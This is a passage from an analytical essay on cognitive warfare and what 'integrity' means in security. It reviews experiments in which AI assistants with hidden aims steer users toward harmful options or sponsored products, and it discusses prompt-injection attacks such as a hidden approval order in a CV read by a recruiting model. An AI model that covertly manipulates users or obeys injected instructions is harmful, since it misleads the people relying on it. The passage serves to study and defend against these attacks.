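Military writers often describe decisions with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model developed by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A commander collects reports, interprets them using experience and culture, chooses an action and carries it out. The results produce new reports, and the cycle starts again.

*Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) uses the loop to separate acute effects from chronic ones. Acute effects take minutes to days and differ by stage. An attacker can flood a headquarters with false reports so that its staff cannot establish what happened, supply a frightening explanation for an ambiguous event, make the commander hesitate, or provoke a pointless action. Chronic effects take weeks to years. They change which sources people find credible and which options seem legitimate, so the next acute attack meets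 less resistance.

One scenario places a military task force in an invented country, Norland, whose government is negotiating to let allied forces use its bases. An adversary has spent months eroding trust in official statements. When a real but ambiguous accident disrupts supplies, the adversary spreads rumors that foreign troops were responsible and that the government is hiding the truth. Within 72 hours, the allies and the Norland authorities must decide whether to pause convoys, impose curfews and publicly blame someone, and whether to continue the negotiations. Official corrections work slowly because many people already distrust officials.

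Rushing and colleagues propose measuring the damage by its effect on decisions, not by how many people saw the rumors. Their suggested indicators include the time needed to confirm important facts, the time from the first report to a decision, and the number of decisions later reversed. For chronic effects, they suggest tracking how much people trust reliable sources. The adversary in their story wins on these indicators, but they acknowledge that they invented the story and measured nothing. A Small Wars Journal article (2026) gives a similar decision-centered definition and compares it with Russian and Chinese operations in the Baltic states and Taiwan.

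The indicators would also be hard to interpret. A commander who telephones three people before believing a report takes longer to decide, but the delay may save her from acting on a forgery. Reversing a decision can also be a sign of good judgment. To distinguish damage from caution, an assessor would have to know the right decision, or at least how the same staff performs without an attacker.

The idea of defeating opponents through their own decisions has an older Soviet form called reflexive control, which the mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed in the 1960s. One side works out how its opponent sees and reasons about the situation, then supplies information that leads the opponent to choose, apparently freely, what the first side wants. For example, a general who plans to cross a river in the north might let enemy scouts see bridging equipment in the south because he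 knows their commander always reinforces wherever he sees engineers at work.

Reflexive control is narrower than NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, in which the attacker need not know what the target will do, and it is closer to an attack on a decision. A general using it wants the enemy commander to make one particular wrong choice, and gets it by giving the enemy's scouts something they are supposed to look at. Confusion alone might only delay the commander, in which case the harm would not come from a choice he made.

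### A model of belief, choice and sharing

Allred and colleagues propose a two-stage model of how misleading information affects behavior. A person first judges what is probably true, then chooses an action according to how much they value its possible outcomes.

The first stage uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "this statement is true", and y the information the person receives. Then

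p(H | y) ∝ p(y | H) p(H).

The prior, p(H), is how probable the person thought H was before receiving the information, y. The likelihood, p(y | H), is how probable y would be if H were true. Multiplying the two and rescaling, so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one, gives the posterior, p(H | y), which is the person's new belief.

An ideal reasoner would use likelihoods that reflect the evidence exactly. The people in the model have limited attention to divide among the hypotheses, and they assign higher likelihoods to the ones they attend to more. Someone who mostly considers ways a statement could be true will therefore rate it as more believable. A person who gives a source no credibility assigns the same likelihood to every hypothesis, so their beliefs do not change.

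This can produce the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer after seeing it repeatedly. Take a reader who starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false. She has a mild truth bias, so each time she sees the claim she treats it as evidence that favors "true" by 3 to 2. Her belief rises to 60% after one exposure. If her new belief becomes the prior for the next exposure, it rises to 69% after the second and 77% after the third. She has learned nothing new after the first, but she counts the same evidence again each time. (The numbers here are only an illustration, and the published model uses a truth scale from 1 to 6.)

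The second stage uses prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. The value of an action A is

V(A) = Σ π⁺ v(gain) + Σ π⁻ v(loss),

where v is how good or bad an outcome feels and the π terms are weights based on its probability. People tend to give too much weight to small probabilities, and a loss feels about 2.25 times as bad as an equal gain feels good. Emotions and goals can change v without changing what the person believes.

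That separation helps explain why people share things they doubt. Suppose someone thinks a post is only 30% likely to be true. Leaving out the special weights, if sharing a true post is worth 10 points to her and sharing a false one is worth −10, then sharing is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so she doesn't share it. If she also enjoys her friends' reactions, worth 8 points whether the post is true or not, the outcomes become 18 and −2. Sharing is now worth 0.3 × 18 − 0.7 × 2 = 4, so she shares it even though she still thinks it is probably false. Allred and colleagues suggest that this is why older adults, who care more about keeping in touch on social media, share more false information online despite being less susceptible to consumer fraud.

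The model suggests three behaviors that researchers could measure. They can ask people to judge whether statements are true, as long as no answer carries a reward of its own. They can watch what people do in a task, such as where a pilot flies after someone gives a false heading over the radio. They can also record what people pass on to colleagues without prompting. Under this model, beliefs, attitudes and clicks are only indirect indicators, because a person can click on a false story without being deceived.

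Allred and colleagues compared the model with one published set of illusory-truth data, from Hassan and Barber (2021). Its simulated ratings matched the average human ratings with an R squared of 0.86, which roughly means that the model accounted for 86% of the variation in those averages. But Allred and colleagues had built truth bias into the simulated reader, so its ratings were bound to rise with repetition. The fit therefore supports only the shape of the rise. It doesn't show whether truth bias causes the effect, since familiarity would also predict higher ratings for repeated statements.

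The sharing result comes from a simulation that the authors did not fit to data. They also have not shown that someone who judges statements accurately in a test will resist a real attacker. For now, the model is most useful as a reason to measure judgments, actions and sharing separately.

Cognitive security also differs from judgment integrity, which compares a decision with and without an irrelevant addition. A person who ignores every attacker but reasons badly from true information would score well on judgment integrity and poorly on cognitive security. Allred and colleagues accept that cognitive security cannot be measured where a question has no true answer, as with many political choices.

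### Experiments on choices

Most research on AI persuasion has asked people what they think before and after a conversation, while a smaller number of controlled experiments have recorded their choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants discussed hypothetical decisions with an AI assistant. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as paying for a product that did not exist. Some participants had a neutral assistant, some had one with a hidden aim to promote a harmful option, and others had one with the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

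In scenarios about emotional problems, participants moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. The gap was similar for financial decisions, although the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 62.3% against 35.8%, and the results section gives 61.4% against 28.3%. The psychological tactics made almost no difference to these rates, so a hidden aim was apparently enough to sway participants. Most participants also called the manipulative assistants helpful. But the decisions were imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own money.

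In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog, which they would then receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five leading models, and the researchers varied how the system promoted the sponsored titles.

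| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

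The last column shows what share of the books a participant identified as promoted actually were, with anyone who noticed no promotion counted as zero. Showing sponsored books first in a chat worked about as well as ranking them high in a search, so conversation alone had little effect. Active persuasion nearly tripled the rate. Hiding the intent made the chatbot harder to detect but also less persuasive, perhaps because it could not push as hard.

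Afterwards, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, so most participants who had kept their book chose to keep it again.

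This is a rough test of whether people welcome influence once they know about it, and most of the keepers seem to. But someone can like a book and still resent how she came to choose it, and most participants had already preferred the dollar. It's also unclear how much harm the chatbot did, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. This experiment shows influence over real choices, while Sabour and colleagues' experiment included clearly harmful options but only imaginary choices.

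*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured political action by whether people signed a real petition. In its experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to AI models for about seven minutes. Some of the models tried to get participants to sign a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while the control group talked about something non-political. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and e-mail address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

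The models and strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. With so few points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The difference is more convincing because giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of the eight ways to get a signature, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

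The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Many of them presumably acted on that existing view, so it would be strange to say the model had damaged their judgment. The experiment supports Allred and colleagues' advice to measure action separately from belief. But its results do not measure cognitive security in their sense, because signing a petition isn't correct or incorrect.

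Participants in all these studies had agreed to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that it may be hard to hold people's attention for that long outside a paid survey. The actions also required little of participants. In another experiment with real money, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that an AI model raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, by 14.7 percentage points of a £1 bonus. The model was told to explain what a donation would achieve, which looks more like ordinary persuasion than manipulation.

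### Borrowed language and missing measures

Critics say the field has borrowed terms from war and hacking without settling what they refer to. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design* reports that the researchers Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal criticized NATO's concept of cognitive warfare for "conceptual stretching", because it isn't clearly separated from related ideas. A definition risks this when it specifies an effect on the mind but allows any means of producing it. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* describes a continuing debate over whether to define the activity by its methods or its effects. If effects are enough, bombing a city to demoralize its inhabitants counts as cognitive warfare, and perhaps an honest speech does too. Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (2026) takes up a related dispute over whether the term means anything more than psychological operations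 with better tools.

Governments have not settled on a definition of cognitive warfare. HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare* reported that the US Senate Armed Services Committee had complained that the Pentagon lacked "strategic clarity" on the subject. Congress required a definition by 31 March 2026. That September, Robert Green's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) found that the Pentagon had still not published one. Green proposes a definition that requires the profiling of personal data, to distinguish cognitive warfare from propaganda that sends everyone the same message. This definition is precise, but it would exclude a forged announcement that deceives a whole market at once.

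In *Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the psychologist Alessia Dorigoni objects to the word "warfare". War implies that both sides know they are fighting, but people often do not notice this kind of influence. The label also groups attacks that work differently. Overloading an office with information exploits limited attention, while a story that flatters its readers exploits their existing beliefs, and a remedy for one may not work against the other. Dorigoni would keep "cognitive security" as the name for protecting decisions and sort the threats by the mental process they exploit.

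Computer metaphors for the mind have both defenders and critics. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scheme by K. Melton that divides cognition into five layers, including a "NeuroCompiler" for fast, automatic interpretation and a "Mind Kernel" for conscious thought. Schneier finds the scheme compelling and its parallels with IT systems fascinating. One reader replied that comparing brains to computers tends to confuse more than it clarifies, and another was wary because Melton is not a neurologist. Melton says the NeuroCompiler is her name for what Kahneman called System 1 thinking. A new name can help if it leads engineers to consider something they would have overlooked. But a programmer can usually fix a software flaw without losing anything, whereas most people could not do their jobs if they lost their readiness to believe what others say.

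Rushing and colleagues answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that the success of cognitive warfare, unlike that of older activities, should be judged by the quality and speed of decisions instead of by audience size. Allred and colleagues offer their three behaviors as a common standard. Both proposals are reasonable, but the experiments on AI all measured different outcomes, such as choosing harmful options in imaginary scenarios, picking sponsored books, and signing petitions. A 39-point rise in the share of people who pick a sponsored book can't be compared with a 20-point rise in petition signing, and neither figure shows how many people followed good reasons and how many were tricked.

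*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in beliefs and behavior in experiments on public policy, finance and health. It calls this measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because the changes may come from honest persuasion as well as from manipulation. An experimenter could get closer to measuring manipulation by giving participants a task with a known best answer and comparing the effect of honest arguments with that of misleading ones. Such an experiment could draw on Sabour and colleagues' scenarios, which already have a best answer, and Salvi and colleagues' shop, which has real stakes.

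## Whether integrity already covers corrupted interpretation

A separate concept such as cognitive security is useful only if the security triad leaves something out. An engineer could reasonably argue that it doesn't, since a recruiting model that approves a candidate because of a hidden sentence has lost its integrity, and the triad already includes integrity. Whether that is right depends on what "integrity" means, and engineers have used the word in several ways since the 1970s.

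### The argument that something is missing

The case against the triad has three premises and a conclusion:

- The triad protects properties of information and of the systems that hold it.
- In some attacks, the information and the systems keep all of those properties.
- Those attacks still cause harm, in the way the attacker intended.
- An organization can therefore have everything the triad asks for and still suffer a successful attack, so the triad is incomplete.

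The recruiter's model is a clear example if every claim in the candidate's CV is true and the only deception is a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The recruiter interviews the wrong person, and a better applicant never hears back.

Jakob's fraud is arguably also an information security problem, because the recruiter bought a system to choose candidates and it chose the one a stranger told it to choose. Someone might object that there are already laws against fraud, and that a swindler who telephones a widow and talks her into selling her house cheaply has not attacked the telephone network. That's a fair point, but the telephone company doesn't decide anything for its customers, whereas the recruiter's system does. If the engineers responsible for securing that system don't deal with this, it's hard to see who will.

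Another objection is that nobody meant the triad to be complete, because it lists goals rather than defining security. Lundgren and Möller reply that international standards, US standards and textbooks all use it as a definition. They add that the three properties don't work as universal goals either, because some secure systems do without them. A time lock protects the contents of a safe by making them unavailable, even to the owner. The seed vault on Svalbard would be no less secure if nobody could get into it for a while. If an artist puts up a magnetic poem for visitors to rearrange, a visitor who changes the words hasn't breached its security.

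These examples show that the triad fails as a strict definition. They are less damaging to it as a list of goals, since a goal can be worth having for most systems without suiting all of them. Lundgren and Möller would still keep the three properties as a fallible rule of thumb. But a rule of thumb can also have gaps, which matter if attackers often exploit them.

That leaves the premise that all the properties survive. In the recruiter's case, confidentiality and availability clearly do, so the argument turns on integrity.

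### Accuracy and improper change

ISO defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. The hidden line in the CV is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so it doesn't change the CV's accuracy. The CV is also complete, because the candidate has left nothing out.

A defender of the ISO wording could argue that integrity fails in the output. If the model writes "meets the requirements" in the recruiter's records and that is false, the records are inaccurate. This argument works, but it applies equally to every mistake. A clerk who misreads an honest CV also creates an inaccurate record, so inaccuracy alone can't distinguish an attack from an error. The argument also depends on how the records are worded, because an entry that reads only "approved by the model" is accurate even if the candidate doesn't meet the requirements.

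US law defines integrity as protection from improper modification or destruction, and includes authenticity. The Emulex release fails that test because Emulex did not send it, but the CV passes because it came from the candidate and nobody altered it afterwards. The hidden line is hard to call an improper modification, since candidates may write what they like in their own CVs and the line was there before the recruiter received the file.

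### Biba's rule and the cost of not reading

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) gives an older account of integrity that starts from how a program behaves. Kenneth Biba wrote it for a US Air Force project to build a computer that could safely hold classified information. Military rules at the time mostly controlled who could read a document, but Biba was concerned with who could change one. His example was a database of interstate transport routes, which many ordinary programs might consult but which military planners would rely on in an emergency. No secrecy level fits this database, because everyone should be able to read it but almost nobody should be able to change it.

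For Biba, part of a computer system had integrity if it could be trusted to keep to "a well-defined code of behavior", meaning that it performs as its creator intended. He listed "the supplying of false data" among the ways one part of a system could improperly change another's behavior, and he compared indirect sabotage to secretly poisoning a person's food. The premise that the triad protects only information and systems is therefore true but slightly misleading, because on Biba's account proper behavior is one of the things a system can lose.

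Biba's definition does not settle the recruiter's case, however. He assumed that someone had already verified that the program worked, so the remaining problem was to stop others from corrupting it. Nobody has verified a language model in that sense. A susceptible model that follows a hidden instruction is behaving as it did when its developer released it, so in one sense nothing has corrupted it, and its only failure is that it did not do what the recruiter wanted.

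Biba's best-known contribution is a rule for preventing corruption. The system's owners give every program s and every file o an integrity level, i, according to how much damage sabotage could do. Under what Biba called the strict integrity policy,

s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o), and

s may change o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

A program may read only material at its own integrity level or above, and write only to files at its own level or below. If a program s reads a file a and then writes to a file b, then i(b) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(a), so b is never at a higher level than a. The same holds for any chain of programs and files, so information from a low-level source can never reach anything more trusted.

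Under this rule, a shopping agent should have a high integrity level because it can spend its user's money, while a web page that anyone can write should have a low one. The agent therefore isn't allowed to read the page. Biba acknowledged that his strict policy made many objects unreadable. That may have been acceptable for a military computer, but a shopping agent can't compare two printers without reading what their sellers say about them.

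Biba also described two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level then drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. The shopping agent could open a product page, but it could not use the credit card afterward unless someone restarted it. Biba found this policy "rather disagreeable" in practice. Under the ring policy, levels stay fixed and a program may read anything, though it still may not change files above its level. The agent could read the page and then pay. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, this policy assumes that programs can process their inputs correctly. It is uncertain whether a language model can do so when it reads a stranger's text.

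The agent therefore can't read untrusted text, can't act after reading it, or must already be trustworthy. Another variant enforces nothing and only records the lowest integrity level of any information that might have influenced each file. Every shortlist depends on text written by strangers, so a recruiter would learn nothing new from this record.

Some designers of AI agents have kept the rule and added an exception. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory. Content from an untrusted source may not drive a sensitive action unless the user has explicitly authorized the exact value involved. The user's confirmation counts as an endorsement, which raises the value's integrity level. This should help if a web page tries to replace a supplier's account number with the attacker's, because the user can see the number. It helps less with a bad recommendation.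 For example, a user who has an agent compare printers so she doesn't have to will see a request to buy printer A for $120. The price is correct, so she will probably agree, even though printer B would have been cheaper over 5,000 pages.

*PerMIT* traces its target property to Biba and identifies its behavioral form as "noninterference", a condition that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Roughly, noninterference means that changing the untrusted input makes no difference to the protected result. In the notation used earlier for judgment integrity, with q as the user's query and d and d′ as any two versions of the untrusted content,

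J(q, d) = J(q, d′).

An agent that satisfied Biba's requirement would buy the same printer whatever the product pages said. Judgment integrity adds an exception for relevant content. It requires the agent to make the same decision on inputs d and d′ only when the difference between them is irrelevant to the right answer.

That exception changes what a computer can enforce. Ordinary software can apply Biba's rule by comparing two labels, without interpreting the file. To apply the exception, it would have to determine which parts of the page matter, which is the job the user gave the agent.

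### Clark and Wilson's checks against the outside world

By contrast, David Clark and David Wilson argued in a 1987 paper on commercial security that businesses care mainly about preventing fraud and error, and that accountants already had good methods for this. A NIST report on an integrity workshop reprints their paper. One of the workshop's groups, which Wilson reported on, discussed the "Correspondence of a System to Reality".

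Clark and Wilson wanted a company's records to agree with one another and with the world. In their model, staff may change important records only through approved procedures. Separate checks confirm that the results are consistent, as when an auditor compares a count of the boxes in a warehouse with the books. The model also divides tasks among several people. In their purchasing example, one person approves an order, others record that the goods and the invoice have arrived, and the company pays only when all the steps are complete.

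This procedure deals well with a swindler's invoice. The clerk may find it entirely convincing, but she can't pay it because there is no matching order and nobody has received any goods. To get paid, the swindler would have to fool several people about several things. Unlike Biba's strict policy, the procedure lets the company read mail from strangers and makes it check their claims.

Checking data against the world works only for claims that someone can verify. Internet Wire could have telephoned Emulex to confirm the press release, and a recruiter can ask a university whether a candidate has a degree. But the hidden line in the CV makes no claim about the world. The recruiter has no outside fact to compare with "suitable for interview", so the best available check is to have someone else read the CV.

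Clark and Wilson also required that any procedure accepting outside data either turn it into a valid record or reject it, and that someone certify it does so for every possible input. A programmer can meet this rule for a form field that should contain a date. It is much harder to meet for a language model that reads free text, because the possible inputs include every sentence an attacker might write.

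### Widening the meaning of integrity

The simplest way to keep the triad is to define integrity broadly enough to include corrupted interpretation. NIST does this in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where an attacker commits an "integrity violation" by deliberately interfering with an AI system so that it misperforms "against its intended objectives" and produces output that suits the attacker.

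The hidden line in the CV fits this easily. So do the prompt injection attacks that NIST lists under integrity in its taxonomy, in which someone hides text in a web page or document to make a chatbot summarize a source wrongly, conceal information from its user, or recommend a fraudulent product. NIST adds that the user may not notice anything wrong.

The definition is close to Biba's idea that a program should perform as intended, so it is not simply a new use of the word "integrity". But it drops his assumption that someone has verified the program. A model can therefore violate its intended objectives even if it has always been gullible, so the definition classifies the recruiter's case correctly.

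But NIST's broad class of integrity violations combines attacks that need very different defenses. An attacker who breaks in and alters a model's parameters commits an integrity violation, and so does a seller who writes something misleading on their own product page. Access controls can stop the break-in but not the seller. The class also applies only to AI systems, so it doesn't cover an equally manipulative CV read by a human recruiter, although the attack may be almost the same.

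NIST also added to the triad when it saw a need. For generative AI (models that produce text, images or other media), it has a fourth class, "misuse enablement", in which an attacker gets around restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. NIST could have made corrupted judgment a fifth class, but evidently thought that "integrity" covered it.

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay by Schneier and Barath Raghavan in Schneier on Security, applies Boyd's loop to AI agents. For a fighter pilot, getting inside an opponent's loop meant acting faster than the opponent could. An attacker who writes the pages an agent reads is inside its loop more literally, because the attacker supplies the observations. Acting faster doesn't help the agent, and may hurt it by leaving less time to check what it reads. An enemy had to get around the physics of radio waves to fool a pilot's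 radar, but an attacker can put a false statement on a web page.

Raghavan and Schneier describe attacks on each stage of the loop. At the observation stage, a sticker can fool a vision system and a string of text can fool a language model. Attackers can distort how a model orients itself by planting text in its training data months before anyone uses it. They can also influence which sources it prefers when it decides, and hijack the tools it uses when it acts. The damage can also persist. If an agent summarizes a long conversation to save space, the summary may include the attacker's instruction, and clearing the agent's memory to remove the instruction also erases everything useful.

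Raghavan and Schneier conclude that agents need "semantic integrity", which means "verifying not just data but interpretation". An agent has to read untrusted sources to be useful, so it can't simply keep attackers out. The shopping agent has the same difficulty with Biba's strict policy. The two argue that today's agents can have only two of speed, intelligence and security. A fast, smart agent can't verify what it reads, and making it secure means checking everything slowly.

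Semantic integrity is a good name for what is missing, but its proponents don't say how to test for it. They ask how anyone could checksum a thought or audit attention, but don't answer. Testers can measure one part of semantic integrity, judgment integrity, but that part may not cover an agent that believes a plausible lie.

Their claim that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations also goes too far. One reader objected that people successfully rely on shops and hospitals, which are full of fallible humans. By the essay's own account, engineers achieved availability through replication, which gets a dependable service out of machines that sometimes fail. But replication works best when the machines fail at different times. Ten copies of one model reading the same CV would probably all be misled by the same hidden line, which suggests using different kinds of checks rather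 than just more of them.

Schneier had sounded much less hopeful about integrity in 2000, when he wrote that nobody should dismiss semantic attacks with the "cryptographic magic wands" of digital signatures, authentication or integrity, and that solutions would have to address people, not mathematics. He was probably using the word differently then. In 2000, "integrity" meant a cryptographic check that nobody had altered a message, which the Emulex release would have passed. His view of such tools had hardly changed by 2025, but he had broadened integrity to include a goal that, according to his later essay, checksums and signatures can't achieve.

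### Adding new properties

Donn Parker, a researcher at SRI International, took up a 1991 paper's complaint in *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy* (1995). The complaint was that defining security by three elements was "dangerously oversimplified", because it leaves out many kinds of loss that security should prevent. In 1998 he proposed adding possession, authenticity and utility to the original three, and the six properties are now known as the Parkerian hexad.

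Possession means having control of information. If a thief steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN, the owner has lost control of both even before the thief opens it. Utility means being able to use the information. An employee who encrypts a file and then loses the key still has the file, complete and secret, but can't use it.

Parker defined integrity narrowly, as information being whole and unimpaired but not necessarily correct. He placed correctness under authenticity, which for him includes conformity to fact as well as a genuine source. For authenticity, US law requires only that a message come from its stated source. If a real Emulex executive had sent out a false release, it would have been authentic under US law but not under Parker's definition.

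The hexad therefore covers attacks that depend on lies, including the printer seller's false sentence about ink. Utility might also cover the regulator with 200,000 accurate documents, because she can't use them before her deadline. The hexad covers attacks less well when the attacker says nothing false. "No customer has ever returned this printer" is true, and the hidden line in the CV is an instruction, so it can't be false. Both are authentic under Parker's definition because they come from their real authors and contradict no fact.

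Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, proposes adding trust and autonomy to confidentiality, integrity, and availability for AI systems. Trust means justified confidence in what an AI system claims when someone may be manipulating the system. It requires the system to track where each claim came from, state its uncertainty accurately, and check claims against independent sources. Autonomy means that users keep their own judgment, for instance because the interface makes them pause before they confirm an important action.

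Neither autonomy nor trust is quite the property that the recruiter's model lost. Autonomy concerns the recruiter. Trust concerns whether the recruiter has good reason to believe the model's assessment. They don't, but the assessment was wrong before they saw it. Aydin deals with this problem under a third heading, "cognitive integrity", which protects reasoning against legitimate inputs that an attacker has designed to corrupt it. The proposal therefore both widens integrity and adds new properties. An attack on an AI agent's decision mostly falls under the widened integrity, while the new properties matter more when a person acts on the agent's output.

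Some evidence supports the additions. In Aydin's experiments on seven AI models, attacks that planted a false statement in a model's source material succeeded 56% of the time in the median model. Telling models to verify what they read often made this worse, in one case by 135%. This supports the demand for independent checks, since a model that has accepted a false premise may also rely on it when it verifies. In a separate study with 151 people, a three-minute lesson on thinking before trusting AI improved their security decisions by about eight percentage points. Aydin takes this as a reason to make autonomy a requirement. The result is a good reason to give the lesson, but training can help people whether or not autonomy is classed as a security property.

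### Breaches and their consequences

Lundgren and Möller think adding properties is a mistake in principle, because for any property on the list, some secure system doesn't need it. They discuss an earlier proposal to supplement the triad with responsibility, integrity, trust and ethicality, and point out that a criminal gang can keep its secrets through fear. The same argument works against the newer lists. A newspaper's anonymous tip line doesn't need authentic senders, and a car's airbag shouldn't wait for the driver's independent judgment.

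Their deeper complaint is that the triad confuses a breach of security with its consequences. In their example of the administrator whose children are held hostage, the breach begins with the threat, and stolen or altered files would only be consequences of it. The breach has occurred even if the police free the children before she touches the keyboard.

They also reject the reply that serious consequences are what make something a breach. In another version of their Snowden story, Snowden hands the documents to an outsider, and the police shoot the outsider before he can use them. Confidentiality has failed, because an unauthorized person had the files, but the result is no worse than if Snowden had crashed his car on the way.

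Their own definition depends instead on whether everyone's access is appropriate. A city official who approves building permits might be deceived on Monday by a developer's report that falsely says the ground is firm, and sign the permit on Friday. She is the right person to sign, and she hasn't exceeded her powers.

A breach is distinct from its consequences. By analogy with the hostages, security failed on Monday, when the developer gained control of what she was going to sign. If a colleague spots the error on Wednesday, the city has still had a breach, although it did no damage. A city that recorded only bad permits would never learn how often developers nearly got one. The analogy isn't perfect, because the hostage-takers could order the administrator to do anything, while the developer controls only one signature.

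It is harder to say whose access was inappropriate. Lundgren and Möller say that their imaginary Snowden stopped being "the appropriate kind of agent" once he had decided to leak. But the official still wants safe buildings, and if the city replaced her, her successor would read the same report and presumably make the same mistake. It also isn't wrong for the developer to have some influence on her, since the city asks developers to submit reports.

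The city can solve this by describing her access more precisely. Suppose she may approve a permit only after the city's own engineer has tested the ground. If she signs on the developer's word, she has used more access than is appropriate, and the definition clearly covers the case. But this result depends entirely on the testing rule. To write that rule, someone had to realize that developers might lie about the ground and decide what to do about it, without any help from the definition.

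Lundgren and Möller anticipate the objection that their definition is too empty to be useful. They answer that it has to be open-ended because organizations need different things, just as no list of kind or fair acts can define what is morally right. This is a reasonable defense of it as a definition, but it also means the definition can cover corrupted interpretation without helping anyone find it. Engineers still need a more specific list of things to check, and Lundgren and Möller's objection applies only to lists that claim to define security.

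Their definition does make it clear that security is always security for someone. The permit system worked very well for the developer.

### Six cases compared

The table applies five interpretations of integrity to what the decision-maker reads. The last row is an ordinary CV from an honest candidate, which no sensible test should reject.

| Case | Accuracy and completeness (ISO) | No improper change, genuine source (US law) | Biba's strict rule | Match with the outside world (Clark and Wilson) | NIST's "integrity violation" |
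|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged Emulex press release | Fails, because the text is false | Fails, because the sender is false | Staff may not act on it | Fails, if someone telephones Emulex | Not covered, because no AI system is involved |
| Seller's false claim about ink, read by a shopping agent | Fails | Passes | Agent may not read the page | Fails, if someone opens the box | Violation, if the agent believes it |
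| Hidden order in a truthful CV, read by a model | Passes | Passes | Model may not read the CV | Passes, because there is no claim to check | Violation, if the model obeys |
| True but misleading claim about returns, read by a shopping agent | Passes, unless "complete" includes the launch date | Passes | Agent may not read the page | Passes | Violation, if it changes the agent's choice |
| Doctored stop sign, seen by a car | Unclear, because a sign is not a record | Fails only if the sign counts as the car's information | Car may not use its camera | Fails, if the car has a reliable map | Violation, if the car misreads it |
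| Honest CV, read by a model | Passes | Passes | Model may not read the CV | Passes | No violation |

The argument against the triad succeeds if integrity is read narrowly, because a truthful CV with a hidden instruction passes both the legal and ISO tests and still does harm. Biba's rule blocks that CV, but it also blocks an honest one. The broad reading used for machine learning gives the most sensible results wherever an AI system makes the decision, but it depends on whether the system did what it was supposed to do, which someone has to find out by other means.

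Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. One engineer may call the hidden order an integrity violation and another may call it a failure of judgment integrity, but they agree about what the candidate did, and neither expects a checksum to reveal it. Qu and colleagues combine the two approaches by treating judgment integrity as one of four kinds of integrity that an AI agent needs. Another is data flow integrity, which concerns whether data such as passwords ends up where it shouldn't. They point out that a biased review can get past the defenses that protect data flow, because the agent never makes an unauthorized tool call.

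The definition of integrity has practical effects once contracts and audits rely on it. Suppose a recruiting service promises its customers "integrity", and an auditor tests the promise by inspecting access logs and looking for altered files. The service could pass every year even if its model followed any instruction a candidate hid in a CV. If the contract defined integrity by how well the system meets its intended objectives, the auditor would have to test the model on pairs of CVs, with and without hidden instructions, and compare the results.

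It also matters whether the definition includes people. A company that uses the machine-learning definition would test the model that reads its invoices but not the clerk who reads the ones the model can't handle. An attacker can write a fraudulent invoice that deceives both, without needing to know which will read it.

Engineers would run much the same tests whether they widened "integrity" to cover corrupted interpretation or added a fourth property for it. If they kept the narrow meaning and added nothing, they would have no reason to run those tests.

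## Influence operations against organizations

Invoice fraud that fools a clerk is common, and people have used similar methods on many other decision-makers. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually disguised effort to change what a target audience believes or does. When the target is an organization, the audience can range from all of its customers to one employee with access to its bank account. It is usually easier to tell whether an operation changed a decision when the audience is small.

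### Employees who can pay

In January 2024, a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, received a message about a "confidential transaction", seemingly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but he put his doubts aside and joined a video call that seemed to include the CFO and other colleagues.

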